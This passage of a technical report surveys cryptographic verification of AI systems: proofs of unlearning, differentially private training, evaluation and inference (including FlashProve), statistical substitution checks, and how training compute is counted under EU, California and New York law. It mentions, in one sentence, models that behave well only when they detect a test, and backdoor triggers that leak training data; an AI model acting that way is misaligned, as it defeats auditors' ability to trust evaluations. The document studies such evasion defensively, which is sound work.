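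Committing to the data before training is a better defence. If the developer has to publish $c_D$ before a beacon value determines the batches, it can't pick substitutes after seeing the gradients. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a proof system for unlearning, uses a verifiable random function to choose the batches, so the trainer can't. Only the holder of a secret key can compute the function's output, but the holder can't influence that output and anyone can check it. Fixing the batches this way doesn't help if the data set contains a near-copy of the deleted example, because the copy has almost the same effect on the weights. The developer must therefore also prove how similar each example's update is to the deleted example's update.

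A developer that commits to its training data in advance can still include text generated by another model that was trained on a forbidden work. The work then influences the weights without appearing in the committed data.

### Noise that nobody can choose

The random numbers used in training are also private inputs, and the developer has reasons to manipulate them. When no public randomness beacon is available, ZkAudit derives the order of the training examples from the Merkle root of the data. This is weaker than a beacon, because the developer can change one random string in a commitment to get a new root, and repeat this until it gets an order it wants.

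In differentially private training, the whole guarantee depends on randomness. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $A$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in A] + \delta.$$

With small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, an observer of the finished model can hardly tell whether any one person's data were in the set. The usual method caps the length of each example's gradient $g_i$ at $C$ and adds noise $\xi$ from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma C$, where $\sigma$ now sets the amount of noise:

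$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{b}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{b} \mathrm{clip}(g_i, C) + \xi\Big).$$

In the one-weight run with a cap of 4, noise values of 0.3 and $-0.5$ give a final weight of 0.62, compared with 0.6 without noise. A company may prefer to leave the noise out because the model performs better without it, as *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) points out. It can also steer the model by choosing the noise values. Replacing $-0.5$ with $-3.3$ moves the final weight to 0.9. Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, call this kind of randomness a "smokescreen" because a cheat can blame any odd result on noise that it must keep secret.

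A verifier can't confirm differential privacy by inspecting the finished model, because the definition concerns the probabilities of all possible models and the verifier sees only one. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves that a training algorithm can pass any test of its inputs and outputs and still offer no privacy, because a hidden trigger can make it output the training data.

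The verifier can't choose the noise either, because anyone who knows the noise can subtract it. Biswas and Cormode solved the problem for simple counts by mixing private and public randomness. For training, the two sides could proceed as follows:

1. The developer commits to a secret random string, such as 0110.
2. The verifier publishes a random string of its own, such as 1010.
3. The seed for the noise has a 1 wherever the two strings differ, which gives 1100.
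4. The relation requires the developer to open its commitment inside the proof, derive the noise from the seed and add it at every step.

The developer must commit to its string before it sees the verifier's, so it can't steer the seed. The verifier can't remove the noise because it never sees the developer's string. The seed is random if either side picks its string at random. A developer that dislikes the result could still abandon the run and start again, so the verifier should require it to register each attempt.

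### Proofs of private training

Confidential-DPproof was an early system for proving differentially private training. According to *PAC to the Future* (2026), it lets an auditor confirm that a developer trained with the promised level of privacy without learning anything about the data or the model. The developer commits to the entire data set. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) reports that the system involves so many equations that it relies on a live exchange between prover and verifier, with heavy communication.

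VeriDP, from 2026, took 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example for networks of up to 11.2 million weights. At that rate, one pass through 60,000 examples would take one processor core about six hours to six days, and private training usually makes many passes. Xia and colleagues name memory as the main limit. Private training is harder to prove than ordinary training because the cap on gradient length applies to each example separately. The prover has to establish the length of every gradient, whereas ordinary training needs only their sum.

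Two newer approaches take less computation. For convex problems, *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* gives a nearly optimal private method. Checking its guarantee takes less computation than running the fastest known training algorithm. With $n$ examples and $d$ weights, the check takes $n$ gradients and $d\,\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ random values. For a million examples and 100 weights, that is a million gradients and 2,000 random values. Like proofs of nearness to the optimum, this method doesn't extend to neural networks with hidden layers.

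*Towards TEE-Certified DP* covers ordinary training on existing graphics cards. A protected area of the server's main processor monitors the cards while they train and produces evidence that they followed the private training procedure. This adds only modest overhead compared with unverified private training, but the verifier has to trust the processor, as with any attestation.

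## Linking a proof to the model people use

A company can prove that it trained a model with all the promised privacy noise, then serve its customers a different model trained without any. The proof remains valid because it concerns one set of weights, not whichever model the company serves. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a routing service, which passes each question on to one of several models, could secretly substitute a cheaper one, and how an attacker could tamper with the text before it reaches the user. Users can't reliably detect either from the quality of the answers. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, mentions that a provider could also run a more expensive model than the advertised one to inflate test results.

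### Three proofs about one commitment

A user who wants to rely on a proof of training therefore needs two more proofs. If $c$ is the published commitment to the weights, the full set is:

- a proof of training, which shows that the declared steps on the committed data lead to the weights in $c$;
- an evaluation proof, which shows that the weights in $c$ achieve a score $v$ on a set of tests $S$;
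- a proof of inference, which shows that the weights in $c$ turn the input $x$ into the output $y$.

In the one-weight model, the proof of training establishes that the final weight is 0.72. If the test example is $(3, 2)$, the model predicts 2.16, and the evaluation proof establishes that the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(2.16 - 2)^2 = 0.0128$. If a customer then sends the input 10, the proof of inference establishes that the model's answer is 7.2.

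The three proofs concern the same weights because the commitment $c$ is binding. By knowledge soundness, an extractor could obtain from each prover a set of weights and a random string that open $c$. If two of those sets differed, the provers would have found two ways to open one commitment, which is infeasible. So the weights used to answer the customer also passed the test and were produced by the declared training.

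This argument fails if the proofs refer to different commitments. A provider could give evaluators one commitment and customers another, both under the same product name. To prevent this, a public register could list one commitment for each version of a model, and the customer's software could check that the commitment in every proof matches the listed one.

### How the chain breaks

Providers often change a model between testing and use, usually for ordinary commercial reasons. Quantisation, for example, stores the weights with fewer digits so that the model runs faster and needs less memory. The table shows how several such changes affect the one-weight model.

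| What the provider runs | Weight | Answer to the input 10 | Proof that would restore the link to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | 0.72 | 7.2 | None needed |
| A copy quantised to one decimal | 0.7 | 7.0 | The published rounding rule turns 0.72 into 0.7 |
| A later fine-tune, one step on $(1, 1)$ | 0.748 | 7.48 | One more training step leads from 0.72 to 0.748 |
| The trained model with an adapter of 0.03 | 0.75 | 7.5 | The sum uses the committed weight and a committed adapter |
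| A substitute from a router | 0.6 | 6.0 | None |

Small numerical differences can change a language model's whole answer. Suppose the model outputs the higher-scoring of two words, where "yes" scores $5w$ for some weight $w$ and "no" always scores 3.55. "Yes" scores 3.6 with the trained weight but only 3.5 with the quantised one, so quantisation changes the output to "no", and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that word.

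The proofs in the last column restore the link to training but not to the tests. The evaluators' score applies only to 0.72, not to 0.7 or 0.748, so the provider needs a new evaluation proof for the weights it runs. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants gave considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running, since this would show whether third parties' test results still apply. It describes such proofs as technically feasible with current methods and commercially useful, partly because developers want to protect their models from insiders and tampering.

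Checking that the commitments are equal is therefore the right test, but a mismatch doesn't prove cheating. A developer who commits to the same weights twice with fresh random strings gets two different values. Commitments can also differ between proof systems. *zkLLMPoT* builds its commitments on elliptic curves and FlashProve uses hash functions, so an honest developer can't simply reuse one system's commitment in the other.

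If two systems use polynomial commitments over the same finite field, a verifier can link the commitments with little computation. The verifier picks a random point, and the prover opens both commitments there. For the matrix $A$ from the sumcheck example, both would have to give 9 at the point $(2, 4)$. Two different tables with $2^n$ entries agree at a random point with probability at most $n/p$. If the systems use different fields, the prover has to open both commitments inside a larger proof and show that they contain the same whole numbers.

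Nobody appears to have assembled the full chain for a large language model. The training link lags far behind the other two because existing systems prove only the training of adapters on top of frozen weights.

### Tests that the auditor chooses afterwards

An evaluation proof is worth little if the developer knows the tests before committing to a model. Suppose the auditor announces that it will test the one-weight model on the example $(4, 2)$. The developer can then commit to a weight of 0.5, which predicts exactly 2, and prove a loss of zero. If the developer had already committed to a weight of 0.72, it could not change the weight after learning the example, and the model would predict 2.88, for a loss of 0.387.

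*zkLLMPoT*, published in October 2026, applies this order to language models:

1. The auditor chooses a scoring formula and a range of acceptable scores. The developer translates the architecture and the formula into public equations.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on the texts, commits to the intermediate values and publishes the score. It then proves the computation layer by layer, using sumcheck for the matrix products and lookup tables for the non-linear functions.
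5. The auditor checks the proof and accepts if the score is in the range.

The standard score is the loss, which measures how well the model predicts each token from the ones before it. If the model gives the actual next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the loss is $-\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.25 - \ln 0.5 = 2.77$. The auditor can use other formulas with the same committed weights. To test fairness, it can compare the losses on texts about two groups of people. To check whether the model has memorised a particular document, it can measure the loss on that document alone, since a very low loss may be a sign of memorisation. To test safety, it can score how likely the model is to refuse certain requests.

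The choice of test texts can determine the result. *zkLLMPoT* cites earlier experiments in which further training on biomedical papers reduced a model's loss on such papers from 1.32 to 0.99, while its loss on text like its original training data rose from 1.19 to 1.63. An auditor who tested the model only on biomedical papers would miss the deterioration.

For texts of 512 tokens, *zkLLMPoT* reports the following costs on one Nvidia A100:

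| Model size | Committing to the weights, once | Proving one text | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 138 to 206 seconds | 41 to 59 seconds | Under half a second |
| 13 billion weights | About half an hour | 131 seconds | Under half a second |

These times cover only a model's main operations. They are sums of separate measurements on arrays of artificial numbers with the right dimensions, and some values for larger models are interpolated, so a complete proof for a trained model may take longer. The proof covers an integer copy of the weights, so the developer would have to either serve that copy or link it to the model people use.

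Proving time also adds up over a realistic test. A thousand texts would take one card about 36 hours for a model with 13 billion weights. Many current tests have models work through long tasks with tools, which involves far more than 512 tokens.

The equations contain no training data, gradients or updates, even though the method's name stands for "zero knowledge proof of training for large language models". A developer who copied a competitor's weights could therefore pass the audit. Like the near-optimum proofs for simple models, the method certifies only a property of the trained model.

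Anyone else who relies on the result also has to trust that the auditor chose the texts afterwards and didn't leak them. The auditor can let them check this by committing to a large pool of secret texts in advance and using a random beacon to select from it after the developer has committed. These measures don't help if a model behaves well only when it detects a test.

### FlashProve

The last link is a proof for the answer a user receives. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that its Frontier Red Team built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion weights.

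The most detailed press account of the technical report comes from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, where 孙 (2026) described the procedure in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*. It works roughly as follows:

1. The provider encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them.
2. It answers customers as usual and keeps a record of each prompt and reply.
3. Later, separate hardware runs the prompt and reply through the model again and records every matrix product, rounding step and non-linear function.
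4. The hardware produces a proof that these operations used the committed weights and lead to the recorded reply.
5. The customer checks the proof on an ordinary processor, without seeing the weights.

Much of the saving comes from the model's structure. Each mixture-of-experts layer in Maverick contains 128 blocks of weights, called experts, and a router picks one of them for each token. A shared expert also processes every token. Only about 17 billion weights are active for each token, so FlashProve has to prove only the work of the experts that ran. It also proves that the router chose correctly, because otherwise a provider could steer an answer by sending tokens to the wrong experts. The proof hides which experts ran, but the architecture is public.

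In the main test, each proof checked only the first token of the reply. Checking more tokens adds little work, because a language model computes scores for the next token at every position in the text it reads. 孙 reports that proving did not take measurably longer when the team checked every token of the reply.

| Property | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Longest text, prompt and reply together | 1,024 tokens |
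| Weights | Public 4-bit version, converted to an integer model |
| Decoding rule | The reply token must be the one with the highest score |
| Reply tokens checked per proof | One in the main test, all of them in a further test |
| Proving time on one H100 | 58 seconds for one request, 223 seconds for a batch of 24 |
| Proving speed in batches of 24 | About 110 tokens a second, counting the whole text |
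| Proving speed in the further test | About 39 tokens a second, counting only the checked reply |
| Proof size | 18.78 megabytes per request |
| Checking time | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| One-off commitment | 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |

The headline figure of 110 tokens a second counts prompt tokens as well as reply tokens. The main test checked only one reply token every nine seconds. The figure of 39 is more useful to a customer who wants a whole answer checked. Larger batches help little. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives 123 tokens a second for batches of 64, a size the software's guide describes as unreliable on cards with 80 gigabytes of memory.

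Proving takes about 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as an 8-bit version of Maverick takes to read a whole text at once on eight H100s. Writing a reply token by token takes more GPU time than reading it, so the ratio for a long reply is probably lower. If one H100 and its server cost $3 an hour, proving costs about $7.60 per million tokens.

This is a large improvement. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only one other system had proved Maverick's computation before, and that it needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. 孙 adds that the earlier system, VerInf, produced a 93.6-gigabyte proof that took 17.7 hours to check. Part of the improvement comes from the hardware and the task, because VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, and the two systems proved somewhat different things.

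### Decoding rules and model copies

Maverick's integer version is a different model from the 8-bit version that the team used for comparison. If a provider answers with the 8-bit version and later tries to prove the reply with the integer version, the highest-scoring token may differ between the two, and then even an honest provider's proof will fail. The provider can avoid this by using the integer version for both the answer and the proof, if its quality is good enough and the evaluators tested that version.

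Commercial services also often choose tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, rather than always taking the most probable one. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, and the service draws a random number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if it is below 0.7 and "no" otherwise. A provider that can choose the number can produce either answer with a valid proof. The relation therefore has to derive the random numbers from a seed that neither side controls, as with the noise in private training.

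Because each commitment covers at most 16 million requests, a service that proved a billion requests would need more than sixty commitments to the same weights. It would also have to link each one to the commitment that the evaluators tested.

### Trusting FlashProve's software

Claude helped to build FlashProve, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team stated and proved the main security properties in Lean. Their theorem guarantees that the slower Lean verifier accepts only statements that the soundness proof covers. The faster C++ verifier is for everyday use, and it gave the same result as the Lean verifier on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so someone still has to read the Lean statements by hand.

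The prover has not been formally verified. An error in it can't make a correct verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak information about the weights, so the developer has more reason to worry about it than the customer.

Сизов reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory has plans to deploy the system.

### Proving that a model found nothing

Anthropic also suggests using such proofs for claims about work that a model has done. Before releasing a program, a company could prove that a certain model spent at least a million tokens looking for security flaws in it and found none. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 would need about two and a half hours to produce the proof. The proof would show that this search took place, but the company could run ten searches, find a flaw in one and prove only the other nine. It could also use a prompt that discourages the model from looking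 closely. The customer should choose the prompt, or the company should have to register every search before it starts.

### DeepProve and other proofs of inference

*DeepProve*, an open-source system based on sumcheck and lookups, proves complete runs of GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2, from the input tokens to the choice of the highest-scoring next token. DeepProve uses the same decoding rule as FlashProve's tests, but the models it proves are far smaller than Maverick.

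According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable's system handles up to 16,000 tokens, compared with 1,024 for FlashProve. It also uses whole numbers for the matrix products. The company describes its measurements on one H100 as alpha results. noze contrasts them with a 2025 preprint that reported 150 seconds per token on one processor core for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights.

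### Cheaper statistical checks

An auditor with a trusted copy of the weights can check the provider's model without cryptography. The auditor runs a prompt and the provider's reply through the trusted copy and counts the tokens in the reply that were not the top-scoring choice. Even an honest provider will have some mismatches, because different chips and software round differently. Suppose the mismatch rate is 1% for the right model and 5% for a cheaper version. In 1,000 tokens, the auditor expects about 10 mismatches from the right model and 50 from the cheaper one. If the tokens behave independently and the auditor sets the limit at 25, the test will give the wrong result less than once in 5,000 tries.

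This takes about as much computation as running the model once more, roughly a seventieth of what FlashProve needs. But an attacker who changes three tokens in a thousand will almost always stay within the tolerance, and three tokens can be enough to put a security hole into a program. FlashProve would detect all three changes when it checks every reply token.

Customers without the weights can only compare the provider's answers with answers to the same prompts from a source they trust, such as the developer's own service. This comparison can reveal a much weaker substitute but may miss a good quantised copy. A provider that recognises the test prompts can send only those to the right model.

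*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) addresses that weakness by hiding the prompt from the provider, either through encryption or by splitting the computation among several parties, so the provider can't treat test material differently. One of its methods, logit fingerprinting, checks the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. For a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, it was about 15 times faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but its guarantees are weaker. Computing on hidden prompts is also much slower than ordinary inference, so the approach makes most sense for customers who want to keep their prompts private anyway.

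The provider can also commit to all the intermediate values of a run in a Merkle tree and open a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. A completely different model would have wrong values almost everywhere, so a few openings would probably expose it, but they could miss a small change to a few values.

### Hidden prompts, filters and tools

Even a valid proof for every token of a reply covers only the model's own computation. Grace Kind, on a personal blog, distinguishes the integrity of the model from that of the input, the settings and the output. A provider can use the right weights and still change any of the other three.

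Most services place a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, in front of the user's text. If the provider adds a hidden instruction to recommend its own products, the model will follow it, and the proof will still be valid for the combined input. The simplest remedy is to publish the prompt. A provider that wants to keep it secret can publish a commitment to it and prove that the hidden text was part of the input. Customers can then at least confirm that they all get the same instructions. The extra computation needed for the proof depends on the prompt's length, and a long prompt could exceed FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens by itself.

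Filters create a similar gap because many providers run a separate classifier that blocks dangerous requests or replies, so the same weights can be much safer in one product than in another. An evaluator who tested the product with its filter learns little about the weights alone. If the filter is a neural network, the provider can commit to its weights and prove its decisions too, which takes little computation if the filter is small. Secure hardware can also enforce the filter. In a design for confidential inference, Anthropic suggests that the protected program that loads the weights could require a safety classifier's signature before the model runs. This avoids the computation a proof requires, but the verifier has to trust the hardware and whoever approved its software.

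If a model uses a web search tool and summarises the results, a proof of inference shows that the model produced the summary from the results in its input, but the provider could have invented those results. Signatures from the search service would at least show where they came from. A model that works on its own for hours may call tools hundreds of times, and the provider would have to prove the inference for each stretch of text between calls.

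FlashProve's proofs also arrive after the answer, so a user may already have run a tampered program by the time the check fails. 孙 points out that nobody can take back information that has leaked through a reply. Users can wait for the proof before acting on an important answer, which takes about a minute for a single short request, or nearly four minutes in a batch.

### Users who receive no proof

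A provider could send valid proofs to auditors and answer everyone else with a cheaper model. Proving every answer would prevent this but would multiply the GPU cost. Random checks are much cheaper if the provider can't know in advance which answers it will have to prove:

1. With every reply, the provider sends a signed receipt containing a commitment to the prompt, the reply and the model's commitment $c$.
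2. Every hour, it publishes the root of a Merkle tree of all receipts and their total number.
3. A beacon value then selects random receipts, and the provider proves those answers to an auditor.
4. Users' software checks that their own receipts are in the tree.

Proving one answer in a thousand would add about 7 to 9% to the GPU time at FlashProve's reported ratios. The auditor would then check 1,000 of every million answers. If 1% of the million came from other weights, the auditor would almost certainly catch at least one, as with 1,000 sampled training steps. The provider could leave the false answers out of the tree, but the 10,000 users who received them would have receipts that don't appear in it. Even if only one user in a thousand checks their receipt, the chance that nobody notices is about 0.005%.

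Sampling doesn't protect individual users, because a provider that swaps the model for ten of the million answers has a 99% chance of going undetected. Users should therefore be able to demand a proof for any answer they have a receipt for, perhaps for a fee that covers the GPU time. Sampling also raises a privacy problem, because the auditor will read the sampled conversations unless the proof hides the prompt and reply as well.

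### Copies served elsewhere

Receipts cover only the service that issues them. The developer may run an untested fine-tune for its own staff, license the weights to a company that removes the filters, or lose them to a thief. A proof about one answer shows nothing about these copies. It also doesn't identify the machine that gave the answer, though an attestation can. Contracts can require licensees to issue their own proofs and receipts. Finding a deliberately hidden copy requires outside evidence about chips and their use, such as inspections, power readings and network records.

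## Counting training compute for a legal threshold

Whether a developer has legal duties for a model can depend on how much computation went into training it. Regulators use this amount, measured in FLOP, as a rough stand-in for what the model can do. Developers report the figure themselves, and Ansari found no jurisdiction with an independent technical way to check it.

### What the rules count

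The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of exceeding this threshold or learning that it will, and must then assess and reduce the risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The threshold dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, that the Commission had not committed to doing so, and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months.

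The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which computation counts toward the total. They don't bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a general rule, providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. An operation counts the same at any precision, so a proof about a fixed-point copy of a model leads to the same figure as the original.

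California's SB 53 sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York's RAISE Act will use the same definition from 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026). Llama 3.1, trained with $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, is above the EU's threshold and below the two American ones.

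| Computation | EU, under the Commission's guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Earlier training of the starting weights | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | Does not count | Not mentioned |
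| Training a parent model for distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training reward models | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations and failed experiments | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Recomputing values to save memory | Does not count | Not mentioned |

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. New York's original law covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). Legislators dropped that rule in March 2026, along with a $100 million cost threshold for other models (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

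The rules also differ for a company that modifies someone else's model. Under the EU guidelines, the company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If it doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of $10^{25}$ for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for others. In California and New York, a "frontier developer" is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to meet the threshold. The most natural reading excludes a company that adds a little training to another company's frontier model, but the wording is unclear. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain such models to check whether the law applies to them.

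### Specified, executed and counted operations

Three different quantities can go by the name "training compute".

- Specified operations are those that the declared procedure implies. Anyone who knows the architecture, the batch size and the number of steps can calculate them.
- Executed operations are those that machines carried out.
- Counted operations are those that a law includes in its total.

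For a dense model with $P$ weights and $D$ training tokens, the usual estimate of the specified operations is

$$C \approx 6PD.$$

In the forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass needs two more matrix products of the same size, $X^\top G$ and $G W^\top$, which add four operations per weight per token, for a total of six. If the developer freezes the weights and trains only a small adapter, it can skip $X^\top G$ for the frozen weights, so the factor is about 4 instead of 6. For a mixture of experts, $P$ is the number of weights active for each token. Counting all of Llama 4 Maverick's weights would overstate its training compute by a factor of more than 20.

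The formula leaves out the part of attention's computation that grows with the length of the text. The guidelines treat this part as negligible if the model has far more weights than a twelfth of the text length in tokens. Every modern language model easily meets that condition. The condition looks like a mistake, because a twelfth of the text length should be compared with the width of the layers instead of the number of weights. For layers 16,384 numbers wide, the omitted computation is about as large as the computation the formula counts once texts reach 200,000 tokens.

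Providers can instead start from the hardware. With $N$ chips running for $L$ seconds at a peak speed of $H$ and an average utilisation of $U$, the guidelines give

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U.$$

One example used 370,000 H100 chip-hours. At a peak of 989 trillion operations a second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. At 35% utilisation, the total would be about $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

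The one-weight model shows how the three quantities differ. Each step takes five operations: multiply the weight by $x$, subtract $y$, multiply by $x$ again, multiply by the learning rate, and subtract the result from the weight.

| What the developer does | Specified | Executed by the developer | Counted in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains for two steps, from 0 to 0.72 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Does the same but recomputes each prediction to save memory | 10 | 12 | 10 |
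| Does the same after two failed trial runs of equal length | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Buys the complete trace of the two steps | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Trains for two steps but declares only the last one, from 0.2 to 0.72 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

A proof of training establishes only the operations specified for the steps it covers. The relation fixes the architecture, batches and number of steps, which determine the operation count. The prover may have carried out fewer operations, either because it bought the trace or because a simple model allowed a shortcut.

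### Training in two stages

In the table's last row, the developer starts the declared run at a weight of 0.2. One step on the example $(2, 3)$ then changes the weight to 0.72. The proof is valid, but it covers half of the operations that produced the final weight.

The same thing can happen with a model near the EU's threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens and later on 10 trillion more:

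$$6 \cdot (70 \times 10^{9}) \cdot (15 \times 10^{12}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24},$$
$$6 \cdot (70 \times 10^{9}) \cdot (10 \times 10^{12}) = 4.2 \times 10^{24}.$$

The total is $1.05 \times 10^{25}$, just over the threshold. A proof of the second stage alone would be accurate but show only 42% of the threshold. Both stages count because the EU guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle.

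If a different company carries out the second stage, it uses two thirds as much compute as the original training, which makes it the provider of the modified model. Its total includes the compute used to train the weights it started from, so it passes the threshold too. But suppose the first company had trained on 23 trillion tokens, using $9.66 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and the second had added one trillion. The total would again exceed $10^{25}$, but the first company would still be below the threshold, and the second would have added only about 4% of the original compute, far less than a third. Apparently neither would have to notify the Commission, although the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative.

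Regulators have little reason to doubt a developer that says its training compute is above a legal threshold. But a developer that says it is below the threshold has to show that its total is *at most* a certain amount, and a proof about some training steps cannot establish this because it doesn't rule out other steps.

The legal estimate is also imprecise, because providers may report a figure that they believe is accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations in good faith could therefore have used $1.04 \times 10^{25}$. A proof can establish the number of specified operations almost exactly, but this helps little if the count omits a whole stage of training.

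### Synthetic data and discarded experiments

Training data can also carry computation that no proof of the training steps will show. Suppose the 70-billion-weight model is trained only once, on 15 trillion tokens. One trillion of those tokens came from the developer's own larger model, which has 400 billion active weights. To get good text, the developer generated ten times as much as it needed and kept the best tenth. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per weight:

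$$2 \cdot (400 \times 10^{9}) \cdot (10 \times 10^{12}) = 8 \times 10^{24}.$$

The European Commission counts all of this computation if the generated text is private. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, and the computation for all 100 counts. The model's total is therefore $1.43 \times 10^{25}$ operations, while a proof of its training shows $6.3 \times 10^{24}$. The computation used to train the larger model doesn't count, although it was $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations if that model was also trained on 15 trillion tokens.

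If the developer publishes the trillion tokens, the operations that generated them no longer count toward the total. It is unclear whether the operations that generated the nine trillion discarded tokens would still count.

The developer could use proofs of inference to show that a committed model wrote the text the developer kept. The relation could also include the selection rule, so that the proof shows that the model generated ten candidates for each text kept. But this works only if the developer admits the text is synthetic, because a generated paragraph looks the same in the data commitment as one from a book.

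Whether experiments count depends on what the developer does with the results, even if the chips did the same work. Suppose a developer carries out ten trial runs of $10^{24}$ operations each. If it only learns which settings work best and discards the weights, none of the runs count. If it starts the main run from the best trial's weights, that trial counts. If it starts from the average of all ten trials' weights, all of them count, bringing the total to $10^{25}$ before the main run begins.

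A regulator therefore needs project records and staff testimony to apply the EU's rule, however good the proofs are. California and New York have no list of exclusions, which leaves more room for argument about what "training" covers. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update California's definition. Among other factors, it must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. They could do so more easily with a count of specified operations from random starting weights to the deployed model than with a count that depends on why a computation took place. But the count of specified operations would leave out the computation used to generate synthetic data, so developers would have a reason to shift computation there.

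### The running FLOP counter

The tap-based design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues includes a counter for compute thresholds. Before training, the developer commits to a cap $F_{\max}$, and each proof of a step then carries a running total:

$$F_t = F_{t-1} + f(\text{spec}, t), \qquad F_t \le F_{\max}.$$

The function $f$ calculates the operations in step $t$ from the dimensions and batch size in the private specification. For the model with 70 billion weights and batches of 10 million tokens, each step adds $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ operations. With a cap of $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, the developer can prove 1.5 million steps, and the next proof fails. Each proof requires one extra addition and one extra comparison.

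A cap declared in advance works with these laws because they can apply before training ends. The EU expects providers to estimate total training compute before a large run begins, and the American definitions cover developers that have started training and intend to use enough compute to meet the threshold.

The counter adds up the operations in the training specification and doesn't measure what the chips did. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also list chip-hours among the quantities a developer could cap, but a specification doesn't determine chip-hours, because faster chips need fewer hours for the same steps.

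The design proves only a random sample of steps, so the verifier can't rely on a proof of every addition to the total. This hardly matters when all steps are the same size, because the verifier can multiply the number of links in the published chain by the operations per step. However, a public total reveals the operations per step, and therefore the product of model size and batch size. A developer that wants to keep that product secret could hide the total and prove only that it is below the cap.

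Reinforcement learning would complicate the count, because generating the text that the model trains on can take more computation than the updates. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, an extension would have to specify the random seeds used to generate the text, so that the committed weights determine every answer. The counter could then include the forward passes that produced those answers. To match the EU's rule, it would also have to include the passes for answers the developer threw away.

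### Larger models, more data and more steps

A developer could exceed its declared compute by training a larger model, using more data or taking more steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that each of these can be detected directly with little overhead. Their design suggests how detection would work and where it could fail.

Suppose the developer declares a model with 70 billion weights but trains one with 140 billion. In a common arrangement, each machine stores a share of the weights and collects the rest over the network in every step. In BF16, the declared model takes up 140 gigabytes and the real one takes up 280, so the network tap would record about twice the expected traffic. The hashed arrays would also have the wrong dimensions.

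**More data.** Suppose the developer declares the single example $(1, 2)$ as the first batch of the one-weight model but also trains on $(2, 3)$. From a weight of 0, the gradient is $-2$ for the declared example and $-4$ averaged over both. The message on the cable is the same size either way, so the verifier has to check its value to detect the extra example. A verifier that recomputes only part of a large batch can't do this and may miss the extra examples.

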